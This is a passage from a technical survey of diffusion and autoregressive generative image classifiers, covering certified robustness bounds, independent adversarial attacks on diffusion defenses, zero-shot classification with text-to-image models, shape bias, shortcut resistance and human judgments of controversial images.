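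## Guarantees and independent tests for diffusion classifiers

The Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) kept 75.67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but only its designers had attacked it. A mathematical guarantee wouldn't depend on anyone's skill at attacking. Chen and colleagues have proved guarantees for related classifiers, though only for much smaller changes to the image. Outside researchers have since shown that one of the RDC's two stages is much weaker than the original tests suggested, at least when that stage is placed in front of an ordinary network.

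### What a perfect diffusion model would compute

Chen and colleagues started from a diffusion model with the lowest possible loss on a finite set of labeled images. Given a noisy image x_t = a_t x + s_t ε and a label y, this model's best guess at the noise is an average over the stored images x_i of that class:

ε*(x_t, t, y) = Σ_i π_i (x_t − a_t x_i) / s_t

The fraction is the noise that would have turned x_i into x_t, and π_i is the probability that x_t came from x_i. This probability is proportional to exp(−‖x_t − a_t x_i‖² / 2s_t²), so stored images close to x_t get the most weight.

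The classifier scores a label by how far this guess is from the noise actually added. Because the π_i add up to 1, the true noise ε cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the soft nearest-neighbor score described earlier. That score is minus the squared distance from the image to an average of the class's stored images, with the squared distance weighted by a_t² / s_t² and averaged over the added noise. The average of stored images is almost exactly the nearest one when there is little noise, and close to the mean of the whole class when there is a lot.

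Suppose that images have one pixel, class A has stored images with values 0.2 and 0.9, class B has stored images with values 0.45 and 0.55, and the new image has value 0.3. When s_t is a hundredth of a_t, the weight is 10,000. A's nearest image is 0.1 away and B's is 0.15 away, so the scores are −100 and −225. When s_t is ten times a_t, B scores higher because its mean is closer, but the weight is only 0.01 and the scores differ by about 0.0002. The classifier's output is A, almost entirely because A has the nearest stored image.

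This ideal classifier withstood every attack only because its stored set included the test images. If it stored just the training images, it would label new photographs by pixel distance, a poor measure of what they show. As an image generator, it could only reproduce its training photographs. A useful diffusion model has to depart from the formula and make sensible predictions for images it has never seen. Attackers exploit those predictions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

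### A bound on how fast the probabilities can change

The certification paper by Chen and colleagues gives a guarantee for trained networks. If the denoised pixels stay between 0 and 1, averaging over noise limits the slope of every class probability, because the noisy copies of two nearby images largely overlap. This limit gives a certified radius, a perturbation size within which the label provably stays the same:

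R = √2 T (p_A − p_B) / [ (2/√D + √(2/π)) Σ_t w_t / σ_t ]

Here p_A is a lower bound on the predicted class's probability, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. D is the number of pixel values, T is the number of noise levels, and σ_t and w_t are the noise and weight at level t.

The radius is only about 0.39 in L2 even with p_A = 1 and p_B = 0. With the classifier's original weights, the average radius on real images was 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level in a single pixel. The paper's main text reports an average of 0.156, but this is for a modified classifier that omits every noise level with σ_t of 0.5 or less. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this change could reduce the classifier's actual robustness, because it then receives only very noisy images.

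They present the bound on the slope as evidence of inherent robustness, partly because it doesn't grow with the number of pixels. But it would grow if they didn't divide each class's loss by D, and for CIFAR-10 it would be 3,072 times as large. The division also brings the class probabilities closer together, which helps explain why the certified radii are so small.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues compared two ways of weighting the noise levels. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, one trained model labeled 94.92% correctly with the weights used in its training, but only 44.53% with the weights of the true ELBO. They conclude that a classifier should weight the noise levels as its training did. They didn't attack either version, so the effect of the weights on robustness is still unknown. Measuring it would help explain why diffusion classifiers resist attacks better than the score-based classifier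 of Zimmermann and colleagues.

### Certificates from noisy votes

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, gives a more useful guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Now p_A and p_B are bounds on the shares of votes for the winner and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.25 and the votes split 90% to 10% between two classes, the radius is 0.32, and a 99% to 1% split raises it to 0.58. The formula uses the vote on the particular image instead of assuming the steepest possible slope everywhere, so the radius has no fixed upper limit.

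The original diffusion classifier expects clean images, so Chen and colleagues derived an ELBO for images that are already noisy. Their first version, the exact posterior noised diffusion classifier (EPNDC), compares the network's denoising steps under each label with the ideal steps toward the noisy input. The second, the approximated posterior version (APNDC), labels a noisy copy in three steps:

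1. Denoise the copy once without a label, to estimate the clean image.
2. Add more noise to the copy, at many levels, and denoise each result under every label.
3. Pick the label whose denoised images are closest to the estimate from step 1.

APNDC behaves like an average of many EPNDCs but needs only one extra pass through the network. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. DensePure, an earlier method, denoises each copy and passes it to an ordinary classifier.

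| Dataset | Classifier | L2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network with smoothing | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | APNDC | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet, 64-by-64 | DensePure | 35.4% | 29.3% | 26.0% | 18.6% |
| ImageNet, 64-by-64 | APNDC | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

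Chen and colleagues tested certification on 512 images from each dataset, using 10,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, APNDC leads clearly at the two smaller radii. At a radius of 0.75, it leads the best earlier method, which reached 52.4%, by about 2 points, and at 1.0 several older methods do about as well. On ImageNet, much of APNDC's advantage comes from its higher accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. At the lowest noise setting, it labeled 54.4% of these images correctly, compared with 37.7% for DensePure. At a radius of 0.25, DensePure certified a larger share of its correct answers (94%, compared with 85% for APNDC).

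The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the usual statistical test (with a 0.1% chance of error) shows only that p_A is at least 0.9993. With σ = 0.25, that allows a radius of at most 0.80, and with 1,000 copies the limit is 0.62. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the noise setting for a radius of 1.0 reduces clean accuracy from 91.2% to 77.3%. Earlier methods used ten times as many copies, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to APNDC. Chen and colleagues assumed that all the losing votes went to one rival, which makes the certified radii smaller than necessary when there are many classes.

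### Certified and measured accuracy compared

At an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, smoothed APNDC has a certified accuracy of 70.7%. In the attack experiments at the same limit, accuracy was 76.95% for the plain diffusion classifier, 82.03% for the RDC, and 84.77% for a network adversarially trained for L2. A better attack could lower these three accuracies, but not the certified one. The certificate applies to smoothed APNDC, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy for the RDC.

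The certified radii are also too small to support the RDC's best-known figure, which is for L-infinity attacks at 8/255. Such an attack can change an image by up to 1.74 in L2 norm, well beyond the largest radius in the table. An L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees resistance only to L-infinity changes of up to about 2.3/255. A radius of 1.0 extends this to about 4.6/255, but certified accuracy at that radius is down to 38.2%.

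### Outside attacks on likelihood maximization

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest outside test. It attacked likelihood maximization, the RDC's first stage, followed by an ordinary network instead of the diffusion classifier. Chen and colleagues had measured 71.68% robust accuracy for this combination at 8/255, using the BPDA approximation.

At half that limit, 4/255, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was 69.57% under BPDA but only 40.55% under PGD without that approximation. BPDA had therefore missed many errors, and the one-round test that Chen and colleagues had cited in its defense was evidently a poor guide to BPDA's strength in general.

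DiffHammer changes how an attack handles randomness. Expectation over transformation works if one change to the image can fool the defense on most random draws. Wang and colleagues argue that different draws often have different weaknesses, so their gradients partly cancel when averaged. DiffHammer estimates which draws a single change could fool together and gives those more weight. It then sends the combined gradient back through one representative draw, which saves most of the computation. At 4/255, the cleaning defense DiffPure had 66.62% accuracy under DiffHammer, compared with 69.80% under PGD. DiffHammer came close to its full effect in 26 iterations, compared with 125 for PGD.

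They also measured accuracy when an attacker may submit the same image ten times and needs only one error. Deep Bayes was also vulnerable to such repeated attempts. By this measure, likelihood maximization had 20.90% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. But its accuracy on unattacked images also fell, from 87.77% to 74.61%, so some of the errors come from randomness alone. The measure is more appropriate for a login system that allows repeated attempts than for a system that fixes its random seed.

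*DiffBreak* likewise attributes the apparent robustness of diffusion-based cleaning to inaccurate gradients and tests that allow only one try. Its theoretical argument is more worrying for diffusion classifiers. Chen and colleagues had found that attacked images did not make the diffusion model produce an image of another class, and they blamed the failures of cleaning defenses mainly on the ordinary classifier that labels the cleaned images. *DiffBreak* proves that gradient attacks in effect target the diffusion model itself, steering its output toward adversarial images. If so, replacing the ordinary classifier with a diffusion classifier doesn't remove the vulnerable part.

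There appears to be no published outside attack on the complete RDC or the plain diffusion classifier. The results for likelihood maximization cast doubt on the 44 points of robust accuracy it added to the RDC in the designers' tests. They don't directly affect the plain classifier's robust accuracy of 35.94% at 8/255, which Chen and colleagues measured without BPDA. The diffusion classifier may withstand changes that survive likelihood maximization and fool an ordinary network, so we can't calculate the RDC's true accuracy from these figures.

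### Why so few people have tested them

One obstacle is the time each query takes. The RDC needs 1.43 seconds per image. Chen and colleagues attacked DiffPure with 200 steps and ten random draws per step. With the same setting, an attack on the RDC would take at least 48 minutes per image, or 17 days for 512 images on one graphics card, before counting the time to compute gradients. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes even longer because it requires a billion passes through the network, or about 11 days at the measured speed of the plain classifier. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues drop unlikely classes after a few noise levels, which cuts the time from about 35 days to 28 hours per image.

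Computing exact gradients also takes a lot of memory, especially through likelihood maximization, because the attacker must store or recompute the intermediate results of every pass. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier automated attacks on diffusion-based cleaning to high memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

AutoAttack may also be unreliable here. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses is sometimes weaker than its standard version. The paper instead uses PGD with exact gradients, averaged over random draws, and finds two purification defenses less robust than their designers had claimed.

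A smaller model would be easier to test. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (Mei, Dong and Xu, 2024) uses a pruned network and fewer diffusion steps, and trains the network to turn a photograph into an image that stands for its label. The paper reports better robustness than earlier diffusion defenses and ordinary networks, with less computation. But this design no longer aims to generate realistic images, so its results are weak evidence about classifiers that compare how well each class explains an image.

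### The current standard for comparison

RobustBench, the public catalogue of robust models, doesn't accept defenses that use randomness or an optimization loop at test time. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that adaptive attacks often break such defenses and that testing them properly takes a lot of computation. The RDC uses both, so it can't be ranked there. The competitive models in the catalogue all rely on adversarial training.

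By Bunzel's figures, the best of them on CIFAR-10 nearly matches the RDC under attack (75.28% against 75.67%) and beats it on clean images (93.6% against 89.85%). The evidence for the RDC's robustness is also weaker. The standard ImageNet test uses 224-by-224 images and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The RDC has no result on that test because Chen and colleagues attacked it only on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

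Diffusion models have also helped adversarial training succeed. Networks trained on attacked images often lose robustness on test images late in training, even as their training loss keeps falling. Since 2023, the leading recipe has countered this by adding diffusion-generated images to the training data. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues use up to 50 million of them, a thousand times the size of the original training set.

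### Diffusion features for ordinary classifiers

A diffusion model's internal features can also help an ordinary classifier resist attacks. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add a fixed amount of noise to an image, pass it once through a frozen diffusion model, and train a small classifier on the features from one of the model's layers, without using attacked images. Their best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack is 56%, with 73% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, one version has 61.9% clean accuracy and 46.3% under a ten-step PGD attack. They acknowledge that the best adversarially trained networks are more accurate on both clean and attacked images.

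The robust accuracy figures are inconsistent. The classifier that scores 56% under AutoAttack scores only 44% under a self-tuning version of PGD, although AutoAttack includes such attacks and should be at least as strong. Another version gets 49% under 20-step PGD but 5% under AutoAttack. Random noise in the features is a likely cause. When Huang and colleagues averaged gradients over that noise, robust accuracy dropped substantially.

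Huang and colleagues then fixed the noise, so that randomness could not hide errors, and trained a linear classifier on frozen diffusion features. It withstood small changes better than a network with standard training, but not well enough to compete with adversarial training. The features also depended less on fine detail than the standard network's did. These results partly support Chen and colleagues' hypothesis that learning to denoise forces a network to use robust features.

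Their own method uses the features as a guide during adversarial training. For each attacked training image, it compares the classifier's features with those that a frozen diffusion model computes, and minimizes

L = L_AT − λ · similarity( g(h_classifier), h_diffusion )

L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, g is a small network that translates between the two sets of features, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Huang and colleagues report consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, on top of the gains from generated images. The diffusion model is not used after training, so the classifier is as fast as an ordinary network, and researchers can test it with AutoAttack as usual.

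## Text-to-image models as classifiers

The diffusion classifiers that Chen and colleagues built for CIFAR-10 use a model trained on a fixed list of labels. A text-to-image model can score an image against any label expressed in words, so it can classify images without further training. Since 2023, researchers have used this ability to compare large generative models with discriminative networks and with people. Nearly all of their tests use images that are unusual but not adversarially perturbed.

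### Labeling an image with prompts

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used Stable Diffusion, a publicly available text-to-image model, to classify images. Their method turns each label into a prompt such as "a photo of a beagle" and, like other diffusion classifiers, picks the label whose prompt helps the model best predict the noise added to the image. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, developed a similar method at the same time and also applied it to Google's Imagen.

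The prediction errors vary much more between noise patterns than between prompts. Suppose the errors for "Samoyed" and "Great Pyrenees" are 112 and 110 with one noise pattern, and 97 and 95 with another. The error for "Great Pyrenees" is lower by 2 both times. But testing "Samoyed" only with the second pattern and "Great Pyrenees" only with the first would make "Samoyed" look better by 13. Both groups therefore use the same noise for every label. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the computation Clark and Jaini needed by a factor of about 100.

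Dropping unlikely labels early reduces computation further. To identify which of 37 cat and dog breeds a photograph shows, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues test every label 25 times, keep the best five, and test those another 225 times. This takes 2,050 passes through the network instead of 9,250. Clark and Jaini test each label at least 20 times, then drop it once a statistical test shows that it is very unlikely to become the best-scoring label. This cut their computation by another factor of eight to ten.

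The method was still slow. On one graphics card, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed 18 seconds to classify a pet photograph and about 1,000 seconds to classify an ImageNet photograph, which has 1,000 possible labels. The table compares the method's accuracies from 2023 with those of CLIP and OpenCLIP, discriminative models that learn to match images with captions.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | Pets | ImageNet |
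|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues) | 88.5% | 87.3% | 61.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (Clark and Jaini) | 72.1% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Imagen (Clark and Jaini) | 96.6% | 66.5% | 62.7% |
| CLIP, small version | 75.6% | 85.4% | 58.2% |
| CLIP, large version | 94.7% | 89.9% | 75.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 97.3% | 94.6% | 76.8% |

The generative classifiers roughly matched the small CLIP model but were well behind the larger ones on ImageNet. Image size affects the comparison. The part of Imagen that Clark and Jaini used works on 64-by-64 images, and CLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell to 63.4% when they shrank its input to the same size. Stable Diffusion expects large images, and its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 15.5% on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32-by-32 pixels.

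### Faster classifiers from autoregressive models

An autoregressive image model breaks an image into a sequence of tokens, each representing a small piece of visual content, and predicts each token from the earlier ones. Multiplying the tokens' predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole sequence, so the model can score a label in a single pass. A diffusion model typically needs dozens or hundreds of passes. The recent autoregressive classifiers use a fixed list of labels, like the CIFAR-10 models, instead of text prompts.

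*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* uses a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which represents an image first coarsely and then in finer detail. The coarse tokens are enough to rule out most labels. On 100 ImageNet classes, the VAR classifier reached 89.3% accuracy with about 4,600 billion operations per image, while a diffusion classifier reached 90.3% with 415,000 billion. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 91.9% with 4 billion. Some of the VAR classifier's accuracy comes from fine-tuning that lowers the likelihood of images under wrong labels, which is partly discriminative training.

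Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, found that the order of the tokens matters. A model that always reads from top left to bottom right tends to base its decision on a few parts of the object. They used a model that can read the tokens in any order, and scored each label y by

(1/K) Σ_k log p(x | order k, y)

with the same K random orders for every label. Going from one order to 20 raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.2% to 81.3%. A diffusion classifier of similar size had 77.2% and was up to 25 times slower. DINOv2, a leading discriminative method, had 82.7% when trained on the same images.

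The two studies reach different conclusions about why diffusion classifiers handle unusual images well. The 2025 classifier was less accurate on sketches than the diffusion classifier, and the paper attributes the diffusion classifier's advantage to training on noisy images rather than to the generative objective. But Sudakov and colleagues' model labeled 45.9% of sketches correctly, compared with 36.7% for the diffusion classifier and 35.4% for DINOv2. They added noise to the tokens' inputs during training, but a smaller version did equally well on sketches without it, so denoising is not the only way to get this kind of robustness.

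### Shape bias and human-like errors

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compared three text-to-image models (Imagen, Stable Diffusion and the autoregressive model Parti) with people and with more than 50 discriminative networks. The 17 sets of test images included sketches, silhouettes, blurred photographs and images with added noise. The human data came from 90 people, who had made 85,120 judgments in a laboratory.

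One set contains images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a classifier answers "cat" for 60 of 100 such images, "elephant" for 20 and something else for the rest, its shape bias is 60/80, or 75%.

Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images, after correcting for chance:

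κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement means both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of images (0.7² + 0.3²). If they agree on 71%, κ is (0.71 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.31.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
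| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion images | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

People had an average shape bias of 96%, and all three generative classifiers were close to that. However, this measure ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture. When Clark and Jaini tested Imagen on the shape–texture images, it named the correct shape on 84.4% of them, so many of its errors must have matched neither.

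The other two results are less general. Jaini and colleagues describe the accuracy of Imagen and Stable Diffusion as close to human level, but Parti did little better than ResNet-50, and the best discriminative networks beat all three. Only Imagen stands out in error consistency, and even its errors match people's much less than people's errors match each other's. All three generative classifiers were also much worse than people at recognizing rotated objects.

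To find out where the shape bias comes from, Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise that diffusion models learn to remove. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78% when they also added noise at test time. A network can therefore acquire a strong shape bias without being generative, because noise hides fine texture before it hides an object's outline. But Parti has a 92% shape bias without diffusion training, so noise cannot be the whole explanation.

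Shape bias is also an uncertain sign of human-like perception. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), networks with more shape bias made more human-like errors on the shape–texture images, with κ rising from 0.066 to 0.195 as shape bias rose from 20.5% to 81.4%. But the ResNet-50 trained and tested with noise became less accurate on the 17 sets, and its errors became less human-like.

### Resistance to shortcuts

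A classifier can also go wrong by relying on a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right label but doesn't determine it. In a 2025 study, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on five datasets with known shortcuts. The generative classifiers were diffusion models for the four image datasets and an autoregressive language model for CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not.

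In the table, "usual" means test data like the training data. "Shifted" means either the group on which the shortcut misleads the classifier most or data from a new source. The last discriminative column shows the best result from four training methods, some of them designed to resist shortcuts.

| Dataset and shortcut | Usual, standard training | Usual, generative | Shifted, best discriminative | Shifted, generative |
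|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA: gender, for hair color | 92.4% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17: hospital, for tumors | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW: region and year, for satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments: group mentioned | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all the shifted data, though it led by only half a point on CelebA. On CivilComments, it lost 11 points on the unshifted data.

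Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to differences in training. Once a discriminative network labels most examples correctly using a shortcut, its loss on them is nearly zero, so it learns little more from them. A generative model can always improve its description of an example, so it keeps learning from all of them. Measurements on CivilComments fit this account. Gradients from examples where the shortcut works soon vanished in the discriminative network but grew slightly in the generative one.

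They also tested other explanations. Training a discriminative model to predict the text as well as the label left its accuracy on the hardest group at about 35%, while the same architecture trained as a generative classifier reached 61.4%. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. The diffusion models used an image encoder pretrained on extra data. Replacing it with a simple one raised accuracy on the new hospital in Camelyon17 to 93.8% but lowered accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%. The encoder therefore explains some, but not most, of the gain on Waterbirds.

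The advantage depends on the data. In a simulation with one reliable feature, one shortcut and about a thousand noise features, a simple generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. When the researchers made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both usual and shifted data.

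Sudakov and colleagues repeated three of the comparisons with different architectures. Diffusion classifiers again did much better than standard training on the hardest groups in CelebA and FMoW. But on images from the new hospital in Camelyon17, the two sizes of diffusion classifier scored 58.6% and 52.5%, about the same as standard training. The autoregressive classifier scored 78.3% and 76.3%.

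### Training data, prompts and text encoders

The text-to-image models learned from far more images than most of the networks they were compared with. Imagen learned from about 860 million, and ResNet-50 from just over a million. Jaini and colleagues point out that ViT-22B learned from even more images than Imagen and still showed less shape bias, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show whether the amount of training data explains the difference.

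Models trained on the same images give a fairer comparison. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. It correctly labeled 79.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 30.2% of ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. The best discriminative network in the comparison scored 81.2% and 20.8%. Extra training data can't explain the diffusion model's higher score on ImageNet-A, but the choice of photographs might, since a generative classifier may make different mistakes from a ResNet-50. On two other collections of unusual photographs, the diffusion model had no such advantage.

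Prompt wording can also affect the results. Using 80 prompts instead of one cut CLIP's shape bias from 80% to 57%, while the generative classifiers were tested with only one prompt. Clark and Jaini found that switching among four prompts changed their diffusion classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-100 by no more than 1.5 percentage points. This suggests that diffusion models are less sensitive to wording, but it doesn't show that their shape bias is equally stable.

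The weight given to each noise level matters more. For the ImageNet diffusion model, equal weights gave 79.1% accuracy and the true ELBO weights gave 74.0%. Clark and Jaini designed their weights to resemble ones they had learned from CIFAR-100 labels, then used them unchanged on other datasets. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) instead learns the weights for Stable Diffusion 3 on the test data. Such tuning can show what information a model contains, but the resulting classifier needs labeled examples.

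The text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers, may explain some of the generative classifier's strengths. Imagen's encoder is a language model trained on much more text than CLIP's, and Clark and Jaini think this helps it connect colors and shapes with the right objects. But Stable Diffusion 2.0 has the same text encoder as OpenCLIP, and their results still differ. On pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, Stable Diffusion matched both captions to the right images 38.5% of the time, compared with 33.0% for OpenCLIP. On ImageNet, OpenCLIP was 15 points better. The text encoder alone therefore doesn't explain the generative classifier's strengths or weaknesses.

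### Tests with deliberate attacks

The ResNet-50 results in Jaini and colleagues' comparison again show that robustness to unusual images and robustness to attacks do not reliably go together. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained with L2 changes of up to 3 scored 53.0% on the 17 sets of unusual images, while its counterpart trained without attacks scored slightly higher, at 54.5%.

Neither Jaini and colleagues nor Li, Kumar and Pathak ran adversarial attacks. The main experiments in the other 2023 studies and in the two on autoregressive models don't include any either. Clark and Jaini compare their shape results to the adversarial robustness reported for DiffPure, which also relies on denoising, but the stronger attack by Chen and colleagues has since undermined the DiffPure result.

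*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) attacked a Stable Diffusion classifier and reported high robustness to white-box attacks and AutoAttack without special training. Fine-tuning with correct labels made the classifier more robust, and its results on CIFAR-10 were the best at the time. But AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack, so these results need confirmation from attacks designed for this classifier.

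The image encoder is an obvious target for such an attack. Stable Diffusion compares prompts with a compressed code produced by a VAE's encoder, not with the pixels. An attacker could try changing a photograph of a cat slightly until its code nearly matches that of a dog photograph. This kind of attack, called a feature adversary, defeated deep Bayes on CIFAR-10. Autoregressive classifiers have a similar weak point in the network that produces their tokens. In the 2025 study, adding a little noise to that network's internal features changed 69% of the tokens, although the decoded image looked almost the same.

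The slowness of these classifiers protects them less than it seems to, because an attacker needs to score only the right label and one wrong one at each step, not all 1,000 ImageNet labels. At the speed measured on the pet photographs, 250 trials for each of two labels take about 4 seconds, so 100 steps would take around 7 minutes per image, plus the time to compute gradients.

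## Whether the images that fool generative classifiers also confuse people

Of the text-to-image models that researchers have compared with people, only Imagen made notably human-like errors, and nobody had attacked the test images. Designers of generative classifiers go further and claim that by the time an attack succeeds, it has changed the image so much that a person would hesitate over it too. Such an image is a semantically meaningful adversarial example. If a classifier under attack misclassified only images like these, its mistakes would hardly count as errors.

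### Images between two digits

Schott and colleagues would call MNIST solved only when a model labels at least 99% of clean digits correctly and its adversarial examples start to look as if they could belong to either class. To check their models, they picked one digit per class at random and showed the smallest L2 change that had fooled each model. The changes that fooled the plain CNN were almost invisible. Fooling the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues took clearly visible changes, but these made little sense to a viewer. The images that fooled ABS often looked like a cross between the original digit and the one the model mistook it for.

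Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also found ambiguous digits among the images that fooled deep Bayes. Both groups inspected the images themselves and did not ask volunteers what they saw. In one place, Schott and colleagues say "most" adversarial examples are ambiguous, and in another they say "many", but they give no count.

The way ABS scores images gives some reason to think that images that fool it also confuse people. If the latent codes are held fixed, the smallest L2 change that makes ABS classify a 3 as an 8 adds ink where only the 8 decoder's reconstruction has it and removes ink where only the 3 decoder's reconstruction has it. The result is a partial blend of the two digits, provided that both decoders draw recognizable digits and the search finds the best codes.

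However, the resemblance can also come from the attack itself. Latent Descent, the attack designed for ABS, mixes an image generated by the wrong class's decoder into the input at every step, so its images contain traces of the new digit whether or not those traces are needed to fool the classifier.

### Confident labels for noise

A distal adversarial is an image that looks like noise to people but that a classifier labels with high confidence. To look for these, Schott and colleagues started from random noise and used gradient ascent to raise the probability of a chosen digit to 90%. This produced images with no recognizable digit for the plain CNN and the adversarially trained network, but ABS gave no such images a confident label.

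The failed search is weak evidence on its own. When the input is noise, the offset η in the ABS formula keeps every digit's probability close to 0.1. Slightly changing a pixel hardly affects these probabilities, so gradient ascent has almost no gradient to follow.

The formula provides a better argument, because a digit needs an exponentiated score of at least 80η to reach a probability of 0.9, and that is about the level of a typical clean test image. An image therefore has to fit its class about as well as an ordinary handwritten digit does. Errors in the search for codes can only lower the score, so ABS should be confident about noise only if one of its decoders can generate it. This does not stop an attacker who only wants a wrong label.

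### Making two models disagree

In *Controversial stimuli*, Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte had volunteers rate the images instead of relying on researchers' inspection. A controversial stimulus is an image that two models confidently label in different ways. At least one model must be wrong, and people's answers show which. Unlike an ordinary attack, this method doesn't depend on the assumption that a small change to an image leaves its true label the same.

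Suppose that model A should see a 7 and model B a 3. The program scores an image by

min( p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) )

If model A gives the 7 a probability of 0.9 and the 3 a probability of 0.05, while model B gives the 3 a probability of 0.8 and the 7 a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.8. Golan and colleagues gave each digit its own probability between 0 and 1, so that a model, like a person, can detect two digits in an image or none.

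The program starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise this score. For the digit models, it estimates gradients numerically because ABS runs a search for each label. It first tests changes across the whole brightness range, then repeatedly halves them down to 1/256, which helps it cross rough regions. Starting from noise also guards against gradient masking. Golan and colleagues point out that if a model's gradients were useless, the program could not turn noise into an image the model labels confidently, so masking would show up as a failed image rather than as false robustness. Any digit that people see must come from the models, since the starting image contains none.

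The MNIST experiment used 20 such images for each pair of nine models, plus 100 ordinary test digits. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. A model's score is the correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings, averaged over people.

| MNIST model | Controversial images | Ordinary digits | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
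| ABS | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.699 |
| Density around stored digits | 0.621 | 0.675 | 0.632 |
| Capsule network, labels from reconstruction | 0.566 | 0.912 | 0.643 |
| Capsule network, usual labels | 0.439 | 0.921 | 0.541 |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 0.565 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 0.459 | 0.890 | 0.538 |
| CNN also trained on non-digits | 0.498 | 0.918 | 0.592 |
| Predictive-coding network | 0.490 | 0.921 | 0.567 |
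| Plain CNN | 0.434 | 0.919 | 0.516 |

ABS predicted people's ratings best. Images that two discriminative networks classified differently usually looked meaningless. When ABS and a discriminative network classified an image differently, people almost always saw the digit that ABS predicted.

The two capsule-network rows give the clearest evidence that reconstruction is responsible. A capsule network represents each possible digit as a vector, from which a decoder can redraw the image. Both rows use the same trained weights. Choosing the label by reconstruction error instead of by the usual output raised the correlation on controversial images from 0.439 to 0.566 and hardly changed it on ordinary digits.

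Golan and colleagues also checked other explanations. ABS has a separate network for each digit, but giving the plain CNN ten separate networks did not help it, and neither did using features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers judged the results by looking at the images themselves and did not test new volunteers.

Much of ABS's success may come from comparing pixels with examples of each digit rather than from its decoders. The model in the second row makes this comparison without a neural network. It places a small Gaussian around every training digit and adds the Gaussians up, which makes it a soft version of nearest-neighbor classification. On controversial images, it beat every model except ABS.

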